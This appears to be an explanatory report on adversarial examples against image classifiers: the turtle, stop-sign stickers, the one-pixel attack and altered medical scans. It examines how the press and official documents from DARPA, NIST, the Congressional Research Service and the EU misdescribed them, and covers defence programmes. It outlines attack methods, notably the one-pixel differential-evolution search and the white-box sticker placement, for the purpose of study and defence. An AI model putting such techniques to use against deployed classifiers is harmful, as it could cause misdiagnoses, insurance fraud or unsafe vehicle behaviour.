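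Device makers may feel more pressure than the legal status suggests. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, even for products that never connect to the internet. It mentions questions about data management, poisoned data and access to personal data. In February 2026 the FDA also recognised an industry document on the security of machine-learning devices, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

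The World Health Organization (WHO) has paid less attention to altered images. Its *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) mentions adversarial attacks in advice on record-keeping, which says that the systems developers use to document their work should be "protected against data manipulation and adversarial attacks". This advice covers a device's documentation and would not guard against an altered photograph of a mole. The document also advises makers, in general terms, to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a product's life. FST Media reported on another WHO paper that warned governments about malicious attacks on developers of health AI.

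### Attackers and unfamiliar scanners

There seems to be no documented case of an adversarially altered scan being used in a real diagnosis or insurance claim. Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two authors of the *Science* article worked, acknowledged that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact "in the wild". The lack of cases is weaker evidence that attacks are not happening here than it is for stop signs, because a successful fraud would leave a normal-looking image and a paid claim.

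Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, describe an attack that concentrates on the diseased area of an image and is designed to transfer between models. Chatbots that accept pictures may give attackers another opening if doctors or patients ask them about scans. The 2026 experiments that made commercial chatbots describe the wrong picture suggest that medical models of the same type could share the weakness, but misdescribed photographs are only indirect evidence that an attack could cause a wrong diagnosis.

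Medical models can also fail without an attacker. In its draft, the FDA warns that a model can learn features peculiar to one scanner or hospital instead of signs of disease. For instance, if the training photographs of melanomas tend to include a ruler, the model may learn to detect the ruler. WHO also cautions that moving a system to a new setting may "markedly reduce performance". A hospital that buys a different scanner could get worse results for every patient.

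Defending against the rarer problem can make the common one worse. Suppose a classifier is right on a share $A$ of ordinary images, and adversarial training lowers that share by $d$. Even if the attack always fools the original classifier and the training gives complete protection, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked images, $a$, satisfies

$$a > \frac{d}{A}$$

In Bunzel's comparison of adversarially trained classifiers, the smallest average loss of accuracy on any test was 3.5 percentage points. Those were not medical classifiers, but with $A = 0.95$ and $d = 0.035$, attackers would have to alter more than one image in 27 before the training prevented more errors than it caused. An attack may do more harm than an ordinary error, which would lower the threshold. Finlayson and colleagues raised this trade-off in 2018 as an ethical problem, because training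 a classifier to stop one person's fraud could cause it to misdiagnose another patient.

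## How the press reported fooled AI from 2017 to 2019

Altered medical images mostly interested doctors and their trade press. The turtle and the stop sign reached a much wider public in 2017, as did an experiment in which researchers changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel.

### The turtle, from preprint to headline

In tests by the student group labsix, Google's Inception-v3 image classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs of the turtle "rifle". On 31 October 2017, labsix announced that the classifier gave the turtle that label "at every viewpoint", leaving out the 18 photographs that did not fit. Two days later, Boing Boing repeated the passage in *Google's AI thinks this turtle is a rifle* (2017). The headline writer changed labsix's "InceptionV3 image classifier" to "AI" and "classified" to "thinks".

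Many other reports made the same changes. labsix's list of press coverage included 24 items on the turtle paper, one of them the university's own release. Eight of the titles name Google, 18 mention AI or artificial intelligence, and ten use "thinks", "thinking" or "thought". None contains "classifier", although Engadget wrote of "classifying" the turtle as a gun.

Naming Google was only partly accurate, because the students had run a public copy of its network themselves. But Vanian wrote in Fortune of an attempt to trick "Google's computers", so readers could reasonably conclude that a Google service had failed. Google declined to comment on the project and pointed him to two of its own papers on defences.

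The MIT laboratory's press release opened with a terrorist disguising a bomb and mentioned only near the end that airports use X-rays. Journalists repeated the airport example without mentioning X-rays. Vanian wrote that criminals could try to get bombs past luggage scanners, though Vanian also reported Athalye's admission that such crimes were speculation. Vice's *'We Should Be Worried' This Computer Thought a Turtle Was a Gun* warned of a suitcase that a scanner would wrongly pass as safe.

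Vice took its headline from Athalye, who told the reporter that self-driving cars were perhaps the most immediate concern, because someone could make a 15 mph sign read as 75 mph. The article does not name the network the students fooled. Sulleyman (2017), in *'Vulnerable' AI tricked into thinking a turtle is a rifle*, named the network and took the phrase "practical concern" from the paper, but quoted nobody outside the team.

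### "Hack self-driving cars"

Coverage of the stop sign had already gone more seriously wrong that summer. Evtimov and colleagues had tested the altered signs only on their own classifier, and they had said in their FAQ that the attack would probably not work on existing self-driving cars.

Autoblog opened its story by saying that researchers had worked out "how to hack self-driving cars". SC Media, a security trade publication, reported that they had "tricked self-driving cars" in "100% of test cases". Global News made the same claim in its headline, *How scientists convinced self-driving cars that stop signs were speed limit signs*. The 100% came from a classifier's results on 15 photographs of a sign, and no car was tested. Replacing "classifier" with "cars" makes a laboratory success rate look like the chance of an accident. In *Driverless cars can be tricked with simple stickers on road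 signs*, TechRadar went further and imagined someone crippling an entire road network.

Outlets also rewrote one another's stories. Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres*, which credits The Telegraph, wrongly reported that the researchers had hacked into an unnamed manufacturer's driving software. Edelstein's *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs* and Digital Trends' *Stickers on street signs can confuse self-driving cars, researchers show* both relied on Car and Driver. Grand Tour Nation's *Apparently Self-Driving Cars Can Be Hacked By Stickers* pointed out that nobody had said which car the researchers used, and guessed that they had built one.

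Morris noted in Fortune that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that the demonstration had not used any commercial self-driving or vision system. He also quoted the team's warning from its list of questions. The other articles left this out, though most were at least as long as his. Autoblog added two useful points that Morris did not make. It explained that an attacker would need to know or approximate the car's algorithm, and it repeated an outside engineer's comment to Car and Driver that cars could check a sign against its location and use several sensors.

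UC San Diego then ran a news item about the paper because a former student had co-written it. Fortune had called the research a preview of how self-driving cars "could be tricked into making dangerous mistakes". The university used almost the same words, but wrote that the researchers had "demonstrated" how cars "can be" tricked. It added at the end that real cars might not be vulnerable.

Technical publications made mistakes too. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) explained that the team had trained its own classifier on only about 4,500 pictures, and that the classifiers in cars were probably more robust. But it described white-box access as being able to show the classifier signs and see its answers, which is closer to black-box access.

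In April 2020, Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* contained a worse confusion. It described how attackers can slip misleading images into training data, and called this tactic a "generative adversarial network". That term means a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce realistic images and the other to tell them from real ones. This technique, which was used to forge the lung tumours, has little in common with adversarial examples or poisoned training data except the word "adversarial".

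### The one-pixel attack

In October 2017, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, took the search for small perturbations to its limit. The panda attack changes every pixel very slightly. Su and colleagues changed one pixel by as much as they liked. If $f_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong label, $x$ the picture and $e$ the perturbation, they looked for

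$$\max_{e}\; f_{\text{adv}}(x + e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert e \rVert_0 \le 1$$

where $\lVert e \rVert_0$ is the number of pixels that change.

Their search method, differential evolution, needs only the classifier's confidence scores, so this was a black-box attack. Each candidate consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The program starts with 400 random candidates. It repeatedly combines them to make new ones, keeping a new candidate only if it fools the classifier better than the one it would replace. On small pictures, this took 12,400 to 20,000 trials per picture on average. The chosen pixel's colour values changed by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, about half the full range.

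The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel was about a thousandth of the image, whereas a phone photograph has millions of pixels. Later versions of the paper show that the success rates also depended heavily on which test pictures were chosen.

| Version and test pictures | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, CIFAR-10 | 73.80% | 73.04% | 66.08% |
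| Later version, a noisier copy of CIFAR-10 from the website Kaggle | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Later version, original CIFAR-10 | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

Changing a single pixel can fool a classifier, but it usually fails on clean pictures. Su and colleagues counted any change of label on the Kaggle pictures, even if the network had already mislabelled them, but used only the original pictures that the network had labelled correctly. On 150 larger photographs, of 227 by 227 pixels, the attack changed AlexNet's label 16.04% of the time.

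BBC News' *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* reported the 74%, the highest of the first three rates. It did not mention the size of the pictures, and it described the systems as "widely used" and "state-of-the-art", although the researchers had trained their own copies of published designs. It was otherwise one of the better reports. It quoted Athalye, who had not worked on the one-pixel paper, as saying that there had been no malicious attacks in real life.

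The BBC illustrated its story on the one-pixel attack with a photograph of the turtle. The caption was careful, but readers could easily confuse the two experiments. According to Decoherency's blog post *A school bus is not an ostrich* (2017), the teaser on the BBC's main news page was about a school bus that image recognition systems took for an ostrich. The teaser probably referred to the 2013 ostrich examples, which did not come from a one-pixel attack. Tech Monitor, citing the BBC, reported that one pixel could make a computer mistake a turtle for a rifle. Sydney Business Insights, a university website, also cited the BBC but reported the 74% figure as "every instance tested".

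Gizmodo first credited the turtle to the Japanese team, then corrected the article, *MIT Researchers Trick AI Into Thinking 3D-Printed Turtle Is a Rifle*. Gizmodo's Australian edition kept the original text, which said the team had turned the turtle into a rifle "by changing a single pixel". Corrections often reach fewer people than the original mistakes. An essay on misleading AI news in the Journal of Petroleum Technology describes an expert who tweeted praise for an AI system's interview and later posted a correction. The praise got about 75 times as many retweets as the correction.

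By April 2018, a YouTube video was promoting the one-pixel attack as an astonishing result. Hackaday (2018) advised readers to check the paper's details and noted that the pictures were tiny. It also called the networks weak and put their accuracy at about 68%, when it was between 85% and 88%. The writer had probably misread the attack's average success rate, which Su and colleagues gave as 68.36% in one version of the abstract. But Hackaday's suspicion that the networks were unsure about many of the pictures was reasonable, because the attack succeeded much less often on clean pictures.

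### Eleven stories compared

The table leaves the access column blank for the one-pixel attack, which did not need full access.

| Story | Names or describes the system tested? | Says the attackers had full access? | Says whether a product failed? | Quotes an outside expert? | Gives the authors' caveats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulleyman, turtle | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Vanian, turtle | Only as Google's software | No | Implies that one did | No | Yes, that the crimes were speculation |
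| Vice, turtle | No | No | No | No | No |
| Morris, stop sign | Yes | No | Yes, none did | No | Yes |
| Autoblog, stop sign | No | Yes | Implies that cars did | Yes | No |
| IEEE Spectrum, stop sign | Yes | Yes, but explains it wrongly | Yes, none did | No | No, but adds its own |
| SC Media, stop sign | No | No | Wrongly says that cars did | No | No |
| Global News, stop sign | No | No | Wrongly says that cars did | No | No |
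| TechRadar, stop sign | No | No | Implies that cars did | No | No |
| BBC News, one pixel | Only as "widely used" | – | Implies that some did | Yes | No, but the expert adds one |
| Hackaday, one pixel | Yes, with the wrong accuracy | – | No | No | No, but notes the small pictures |

Eleven stories are too few to measure the coverage as a whole, but these often leave out the same things. Only two of the nine stories about the turtle and the stop sign mention how much access the attackers had to the AI system, which determines who could carry out such an attack. Only two of the eleven quote an outside expert, and one of those took its quotation from another magazine.

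### Where the exaggeration began

Most of the alarm in the coverage came from researchers and their universities. Global News took its warning of "severe consequences" from the stop-sign paper. Athalye told Vice that people should be worried, and labsix wrote that adversarial examples were a much larger problem for real-world systems than previously thought. The MIT CSAIL release quoted Athalye as saying that "something is broken" in neural networks, and added that the method might even make an object invisible to them. MIT News, the university's main news service, later highlighted a line from New Scientist about driverless cars missing pedestrians and cameras misidentifying guns.

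The researchers had a reason to speak this way. Athalye complained to Vice that few people worked on defences because nobody took the problem seriously in practice, and a dull announcement would not have changed that. Universities could also be precise, as when Tech Policy Lab wrote in December 2017 that the stop signs had fooled "the researchers' road sign classifier in lab testing", a description that is short, clear and correct.

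There appears to be no systematic study of how the press covered adversarial examples. The closest evidence comes from health research, where a team including Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University compared journal articles with the press releases and news stories about them. According to Time's *Can You Really Trust the Health News You Read Online?*, 40% of the releases contained exaggerated advice, and the news stories added little more exaggeration. MDedge reports that news stories were 6.5 times as likely to contain exaggeration when the release did. This is a correlation, but it fits the coverage of the turtle, in which the phrase "every viewpoint" came from the students' own announcement.

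Exaggeration did not seem to win the releases more coverage. Only about one release in ten contained caveats, and the researchers found no sign that these deterred journalists (The Independent, *Bad science reporting blamed on exaggerations in university press releases*). If the same holds for AI, press offices would lose little coverage by including caveats. The turtle release did include them, but journalists mostly ignored them, perhaps because they came after the mention of a bomb.

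News about other scientific topics can also lack outside experts. Aike Vonk examined over 100 news stories on ocean plastic and dozens of press releases. She explains in Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation* that journalists often copied much of a university's release without asking other scientists.

### Why the stories thinned out

Nobody seems to have counted these stories by year, so it is hard to say when interest faded. One clue is that labsix lists 24 items about the turtle but only eight about its attack on Google Cloud Vision, which it announced seven weeks later. The second attack should have mattered more to the public, because this time a Google product had failed. Five of the eight titles name Google, which was more justified than in the earlier coverage. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that relevance to real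 products did not determine how much coverage an experiment received.

The most likely reasons are that the surprise had worn off and that the new attack produced only digital pictures, with no odd object to film. Some journalists returned to the earlier turtle. Tom's Hardware's *MIT CSAIL Researchers Show How Vulnerable AI Is To Hacking* reported the Cloud Vision attack with a warning that airport software might mistake a turtle for a gun. Some later coverage explained more. MIT News quotes a Wired article in which Louise Matsakis wrote that fooled algorithms are not hallucinating but "seeing something that people don't".

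Research continued. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites later work on pathology images, facial expressions and high-resolution pictures, little of which became general news. Headlines about fooled cars returned in 2020, when McAfee put a strip of tape on a speed limit sign and a real Tesla misread it.

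## How defence and government documents used the examples

While journalists mostly used the famous examples to tell a surprising story, officials and policy researchers used them to argue for research money, security testing and regulation. Some of these officials and researchers made the same mistake as the press and described the stop-sign classifier as if it were part of a car.

### One stop sign in three versions

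Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues had themselves trained the classifier that labelled the stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in their 2017 experiment. They did not test the sign on any car's own software.

In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the American military, announced a programme to protect machine learning from adversarial attacks. In the announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA attributed the misreading of a stop sign to machine learning "used by a self-driving car" and said that in a real attack the car "would accelerate through the stop sign".

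DARPA repeated the wrong label but attributed it to a different system. It assumed that a car would find the sign in a street and misread it, and that the car's planning software would then speed up at a junction because of that single reading. But the common detectors that Lu and colleagues tried had still recognised the sign as a stop sign. DARPA used the example to justify a new generation of defences that would work against many kinds of attack.

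Later that year, policy researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center changed more of the story in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*. In the report, a few pieces of tape turn the stop sign into a green light "in the eyes of a self-driving car". The introduction describes a hypothetical terrorist who needs only electrical tape and a good pair of walking shoes. By taping signs at the largest junctions in major cities, the terrorist could bring the transport system "to its knees" for $1.50.

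Evtimov and colleagues' classifier could not have output "green light", because it only distinguished 17 types of road sign. Changing the label to "green light" makes a crash seem more likely, since a green light gives a car priority and a speed limit sign does not. Replacing the stickers with tape makes the attack seem easier. The team had used the classifier's weights to work out where to put each sticker, then adjusted the stickers by hand. A terrorist would first need a copy of the car's image-recognition model, or a pattern that transferred to it. Stopping a whole city's traffic would also take a pattern that worked on many makes of car, but in later tests on production cars, most patterns failed on most models.

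Part of the scenario soon looked less far-fetched. In 2020, McAfee fooled a Tesla with a strip of black tape, but the tape was on a speed limit sign and the car's mistake was much more ordinary than the one in the scenario.

The Belfer Center paper used its version to argue for "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for companies that handle card payments. Organisations would assess the risk of attack before they deployed an AI system, make attacks harder to carry out and plan their response. Regulators would require this for government systems and for private uses where an attack could do severe harm. These proposals are sensible even without the imagined terrorist attack on traffic. The paper also lists content filters among the systems most at risk, and spammers had been evading those for 15 years. That record is better evidence for such rules than the imagined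 attack, though it does much less to support the claim that the danger to cars was "already here".

### What other policy papers did with the examples

An accurate account of the stop sign example predates both of these documents. In December 2018 Dawn Song, a co-author of the sticker paper, spoke at a workshop on adversarial attacks. The National Academies' *Plenary Session* (2019) records her explaining that an altered stop sign can fool "an image classification system". She mentioned self-driving cars as a reason to care about the result, not as the system that had failed. Song also said that researchers had proposed more than 100 defences in 18 months and that none was sufficient.

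The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) gave members of Congress a less reliable account. It uses three of the examples, in two different sections. The panda appears under "Predictability", after a passage on AI systems that fail in unexpected ways. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the network's weights to compute the pattern they added to the photograph, but the report calls it "random distortion".

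This mistake could lead to the wrong remedy, because a reader who believes that random noise turns pandas into gibbons may ask the military to test its systems in rain, dust and poor light. Those tests are useful, but they would almost never find an adversarial example, which someone has to search for. The paper does explain under "Exploitation" that adversaries might cause such errors deliberately.

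The other two examples appear in that later section. The Congressional Research Service writes that the researchers who taped the stop sign attacked an image classifier "on a semiautonomous vehicle". It took its picture of the sign from an IEEE Spectrum article, but that article explained that the team had trained its own classifier, so the claim about a vehicle did not come from there. The Service correctly tells Congress that the attackers had access to the training data and the algorithm, which most newspapers had left out. It then contrasts this with an attack by MIT students, who had no such access but got a classifier to label a photograph of rifles as a helicopter. That account is accurate, and the example is the most relevant of the three to security because the classifier was a commercial Google service. The passage ends with a modest call for better data security, cybersecurity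 and testing.

A month later, Lohn (2020) treated the stop sign as a hypothetical in *Hacking AI*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre. If attackers made a car's vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, Lohn explains, the car might still stop because its radar or laser sensor had detected crossing traffic. It might also have a rule against crossing a blind junction at high speed. One of the paper's main recommendations is therefore to build systems with redundant parts and opportunities for people to step in, because defences inside the model keep failing.

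Lohn also made a new adversarial example to show how easy the method had become. A public image classifier labelled a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown landmark, "castle" with 85.8% confidence. After a series of small changes to the photograph, the classifier labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. The attack used published techniques and a free online computing service. This is good evidence that the skill and cost required had fallen. It provides little evidence about products, since the attack used a digital file and a model that anyone can download.

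Lohn opened with Tencent's test, in which stickers on the road reportedly sent a Tesla into the wrong lane. The opening describes a driver leaning back as the car speeds towards distant skyscrapers, and the ominous music in Tencent's video. The scene is dramatic, but Tencent had at least tested a car that people could buy. Lohn cautiously concluded that policymakers should weigh the risks of machine learning case by case rather than ban it, and that the United States would often lose more than it gained by attacking other countries' systems in this way.

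The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, did not mention the panda, turtle or stop sign in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a summary chapter from its final report of March 2021. The commission wrote that the threat of adversarial attacks "is not hypothetical" and pointed to attacks on commercial systems. It also cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. An agency can check this kind of evidence against its own systems more easily than it can check a story about a terrorist using tape to fool an AI system. The commission recommended that every government agency adopt a framework for analysing such attacks, and that the government create dedicated red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

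### DARPA's programme against deception

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), six days after the announcement about the self-driving car. The call does not mention the car. It mentions "placing stickers on a street sign" once, as an example of a physical attack. DARPA evidently had an accurate description of the experiment in the same month that it published the inaccurate one. Researchers applying for the money would have known the original experiment, while most readers of a press announcement would not.

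GARD aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and a way to test those defences under realistic conditions. Existing defences had tended to stop the attacks their designers anticipated but fail against new ones. The programme covered pictures, sound and video, as well as attacks on training data. Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world.

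DARPA excluded attacks on military systems from GARD because the programme was basic research. It also excluded general robustness to noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that random noise would almost never create. Congress's researchers later blurred this distinction between attacks and noise in their account of the panda.

The call defines success with two scores. Let $N$ be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it and $P$ its accuracy under attack without a defence. Let $B$ be its accuracy under the same attack with a standard existing defence, and $M$ its accuracy with the new one. The scores are

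$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M - P}{N - P}, \qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M - P}{B - P}$$

The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The second divides the points the new defence recovers by the points an existing defence recovers. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 30%, and a new one brings it back to 70%. The new defence recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, so the first score is 0.75. The existing defence recovers 20, so the second score is 3.

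| Phase | Share of lost accuracy recovered | Improvement over existing defence, pictures | Improvement over existing defence, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | Over 0.3 | Over 1.3 | Over 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | Over 0.7 | Over 2 | Over 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | Over 0.95 | Over 3 | Over 100 |

The targets in the last row are harder to meet than they look, because a defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed. A new defence can triple the existing defence's recovery only if the existing one recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy. It can reach a factor of 100 on sound or video only if the existing one recovers less than 1%. DARPA was therefore aiming for near-perfect protection in fields where it expected current methods to be almost useless.

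In 2020 Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology won a contract to lead one of the teams. Intel illustrated the news with a photograph of staff demonstrating an adversarial T-shirt.

GARD's most visible results are testing tools, which DARPA (2021) released to the public. The Armory platform runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios and lets researchers vary the conditions. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD extended. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers reproduce printed-patch attacks on detectors. Google contributed deliberately flawed defences so that people could practise finding the faults. This exercise reflects a common problem in the field, where developers believed that a defence worked against many attacks, then found that a minor change to an attack defeated it.

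In a March 2024 CSIS interview, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art" defences and that the agency had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. He also described the stop sign more carefully than the 2019 announcement had. He called it a "classical" example in which a sticker makes "a machine learning system" err, and noted that an attacker can sometimes make such stickers "with knowledge of that algorithm". He added a military example of his own, a patch that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus, but cited no experiment.

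The programme was then winding down. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. A handover to another office is not evidence that the tools protect any system in use. DARPA's own page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the tools but not the defences' scores.

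The RobustBench ranking gives a rough idea of how far the field still was from GARD's final target, which was to recover 0.95 of the accuracy lost to attacks. The ranking's best classifier for small colour photographs is right 75.28% of the time under attack. If an undefended network is right 95% of the time on ordinary pictures and always wrong under attack, that classifier recovers about 0.79 of the lost accuracy. RobustBench also tests only small digital changes, which are simpler than a sticker in a street.

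### NIST's taxonomy and the EU's AI Act

NIST instead tried to get people to use the same terms. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the stage in a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A threat model has to cover the same points. Following the document is voluntary, but other standards and guidance can use its terms.

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive systems, such as classifiers and detectors, from systems that generate text or images. Attacks on predictive systems fall into three groups. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a finished model, as with the panda, the turtle and the stickered stop sign. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the model or its training data. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. For generative systems, NIST adds ways of misusing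 or hijacking a chatbot, including jailbreaks.

Policy writers could have avoided most of the errors in their retellings by using these categories. Under NIST's scheme, the stop sign is a white-box evasion attack on a classifier, which requires knowledge of the model, so it doesn't fit the claim that a terrorist would need only tape. But NIST's own introduction is less precise. Its list of well-known cases includes the people in glasses in "high-security settings", stop signs mistaken for speed limit signs, and autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes. A reader could easily take all of these for incidents on real roads and at real checkpoints.

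The European Union has gone further and made protection against adversarial examples a legal duty. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and another requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change how the system behaves. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including data poisoning and inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion".

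The article sets no minimum score like GARD's 0.95, so a lot will depend on technical standards and on what regulators consider appropriate. The phrase about third parties also fits an outsider with stickers better than it fits a dermatologist who alters a photograph the clinic expects them to take.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts.

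Article 15 of the AI Act does not directly cover the two scenarios that policy writers liked best. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not apply to military software that mistakes a tank for a school bus. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle rules. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for cars, but Article 15 does not itself oblige a carmaker to protect sign-recognition software against stickers.

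### Did the images cause these measures?

Officials often choose an illustration after they have made a decision, so a stop sign in the first paragraph of a policy paper does not show that the example led to the policy. DARPA, for example, had already created GARD when it told the public about the self-driving car. Drafts, budget requests and interviews with the decision-makers would be better evidence. Researchers can also check whether the policy has any feature that the example would explain, and whether institutions that did not use the images reached the same conclusions.

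In its call for proposals for GARD, DARPA argued that attacks were multiplying, defences kept failing, and some theoretical work suggested that attacks on deep networks were inevitable. That argument did not depend on a famous picture. But the call also describes physical attacks as "of prime importance to real systems", and its only example of one is the street sign from the sticker experiment. That experiment may well have helped persuade DARPA to require physical tests. If so, it served as research evidence, and its fame may have made little difference.

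The American commission is better evidence that the images did not play a large role. In *AI SECURITY*, an excerpt from their 2023 book, Siva Kumar and Anderson credit the commission's report with persuading Congress to fund work on securing military AI. They link the report to defence spending for fiscal 2021, but the final report came out in March 2021, after that year's defence act had become law, so only the commission's earlier reports could have had this effect. Siva Kumar also has an interest in the claim, because he co-wrote the survey of 28 organisations and the article the commission cited on attacks against commercial systems. If they are right, though, the argument that persuaded Congress relied on commercial systems and a survey at least as much as on the panda example.

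Siva Kumar and Anderson nevertheless called their book *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, evidently because they thought a sticker would attract more readers than a survey. They also include another well-known image, a photograph of a sweater designed to hide its wearer from detectors, but warn in the caption that the sweater works only in a controlled setting and is generally ineffective against real surveillance.

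OpenAI's 2017 explainer, which used the panda as its illustration, defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed "to cause the model to make a mistake". The European Commission used almost the same words in its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, and they remain in Article 15. Researchers' vocabulary clearly reached the law, but the definition was so common by 2021 that the drafters could have found it in many places. The shared phrase also cannot show that a picture persuaded anyone to vote for the article, though the Commission's working papers might.

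On this evidence, the images mostly illustrated measures that had other causes. Attacks on commercial software and the research behind the images mattered more. The images may still have had an indirect effect by making an obscure technical problem familiar to people who decide budgets, but nobody appears to have measured this.

### The examples in official documents since 2025

NIST, in its introduction, and DARPA were still using the stop sign as an example in 2025. The FDA's draft guidance from that year describes altered inputs only in general terms, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act, whose application was postponed in 2026, uses the term "adversarial examples" without describing any.

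DARPA's use of the stop sign changed the most. In 2019 the agency told the public that the stickers on the sign had tricked a self-driving car. In March 2025 it presented a new programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to possible applicants. One slide from the presentation states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" (Bastian, 2025). The same slide cites the sticker paper.

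*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA's announcement of the programme, attributes the caution to the conditions of earlier research. Researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's internals, so their results might not carry over to military operations. The slide's statement is too broad if it covers civilian products, because McAfee had fooled a production car and spammers had been evading deployed filters for two decades. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, makes the narrower and more defensible claim that nobody had demonstrated such attacks against military AI in the field, and concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

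In 2019, DARPA cited the stop-sign experiment as evidence that the danger was acute. In 2025, it cited the same experiment to show what laboratory work had left unanswered, and asked for money to find the answers. By then, RAND had also begun to test how feasible such attacks would be outside the laboratory.

SABER is meant to build a red team and let it attack working military systems. In the first exercise, the team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its mission. It may combine physical objects and adversarial examples with hacking and radio interference, as a real enemy would. Bastian defines the team's effectiveness as

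$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. The score rises when an attack does more damage or becomes quicker or cheaper. The red team should raise its score by 40% over the nine months of each exercise.

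Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 km/h, so that $P$ is 0.8, while $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5. The score is about 1.67. If the team halves the time and cost, the score rises 38% to 2.31, which brings the team close to its target without slowing the vehicle any further. This is a reasonable measure for an army, because an attack that takes an afternoon to prepare is a greater threat than an equally damaging one that takes months. The sticker paper reported how often the classifier misread the sign, but it did not measure how long a real attacker would need or what the attack would cost.

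## What sceptics of deep learning argued from the examples

Defence agencies and regulators treated adversarial examples as a security problem. Critics of deep learning also used them as evidence about whether neural networks understand anything. Put formally, which the critics did not do, the argument is:

1. A system that understood what a panda is would keep its answer when someone altered a photograph but left the panda plainly visible.
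2. Image classifiers change their answers after such alterations.
3. So image classifiers match surface patterns and do not understand what the pictures show.

The second premise is secure. The dispute concerns the first premise and the step to the conclusion.

### The Potemkin village

Goodfellow and colleagues made an early version of the argument in the paper with the panda. They wrote that modern classifiers, even those with excellent test scores, "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village", a row of false house fronts, because it works on ordinary pictures but fails on inputs that would almost never occur naturally.

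Goodfellow and colleagues did not mean this as a criticism of deep learning in particular. They noted that people had often read the results that way, although simple linear classifiers have the same flaw. They called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided" because deep networks, unlike linear classifiers, could in principle escape the flaw. To resist small perturbations, a model has to keep its answer steady around each training picture and still give different answers to different pictures. A linear model cannot do both. A network with enough units can approximate any function, so some setting of its weights would resist such perturbations. They admitted that the theorem behind this does not guarantee that training will find that setting.

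Training still has not found it for photographs, as the rankings of defended classifiers show. The reply also doesn't address the argument about understanding. Nobody thinks a linear classifier understands pandas, so sharing its weakness is no evidence that a deep network does.

### Marcus and Mitchell

In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten concerns about the technique. For the ninth, that its answers "often cannot be fully trusted", he cited the stickered stop sign, the turtle, and a captioning system that mistook a sticker-covered parking sign for a well-stocked refrigerator. In a later passage about hype, he wrote that "no healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle".

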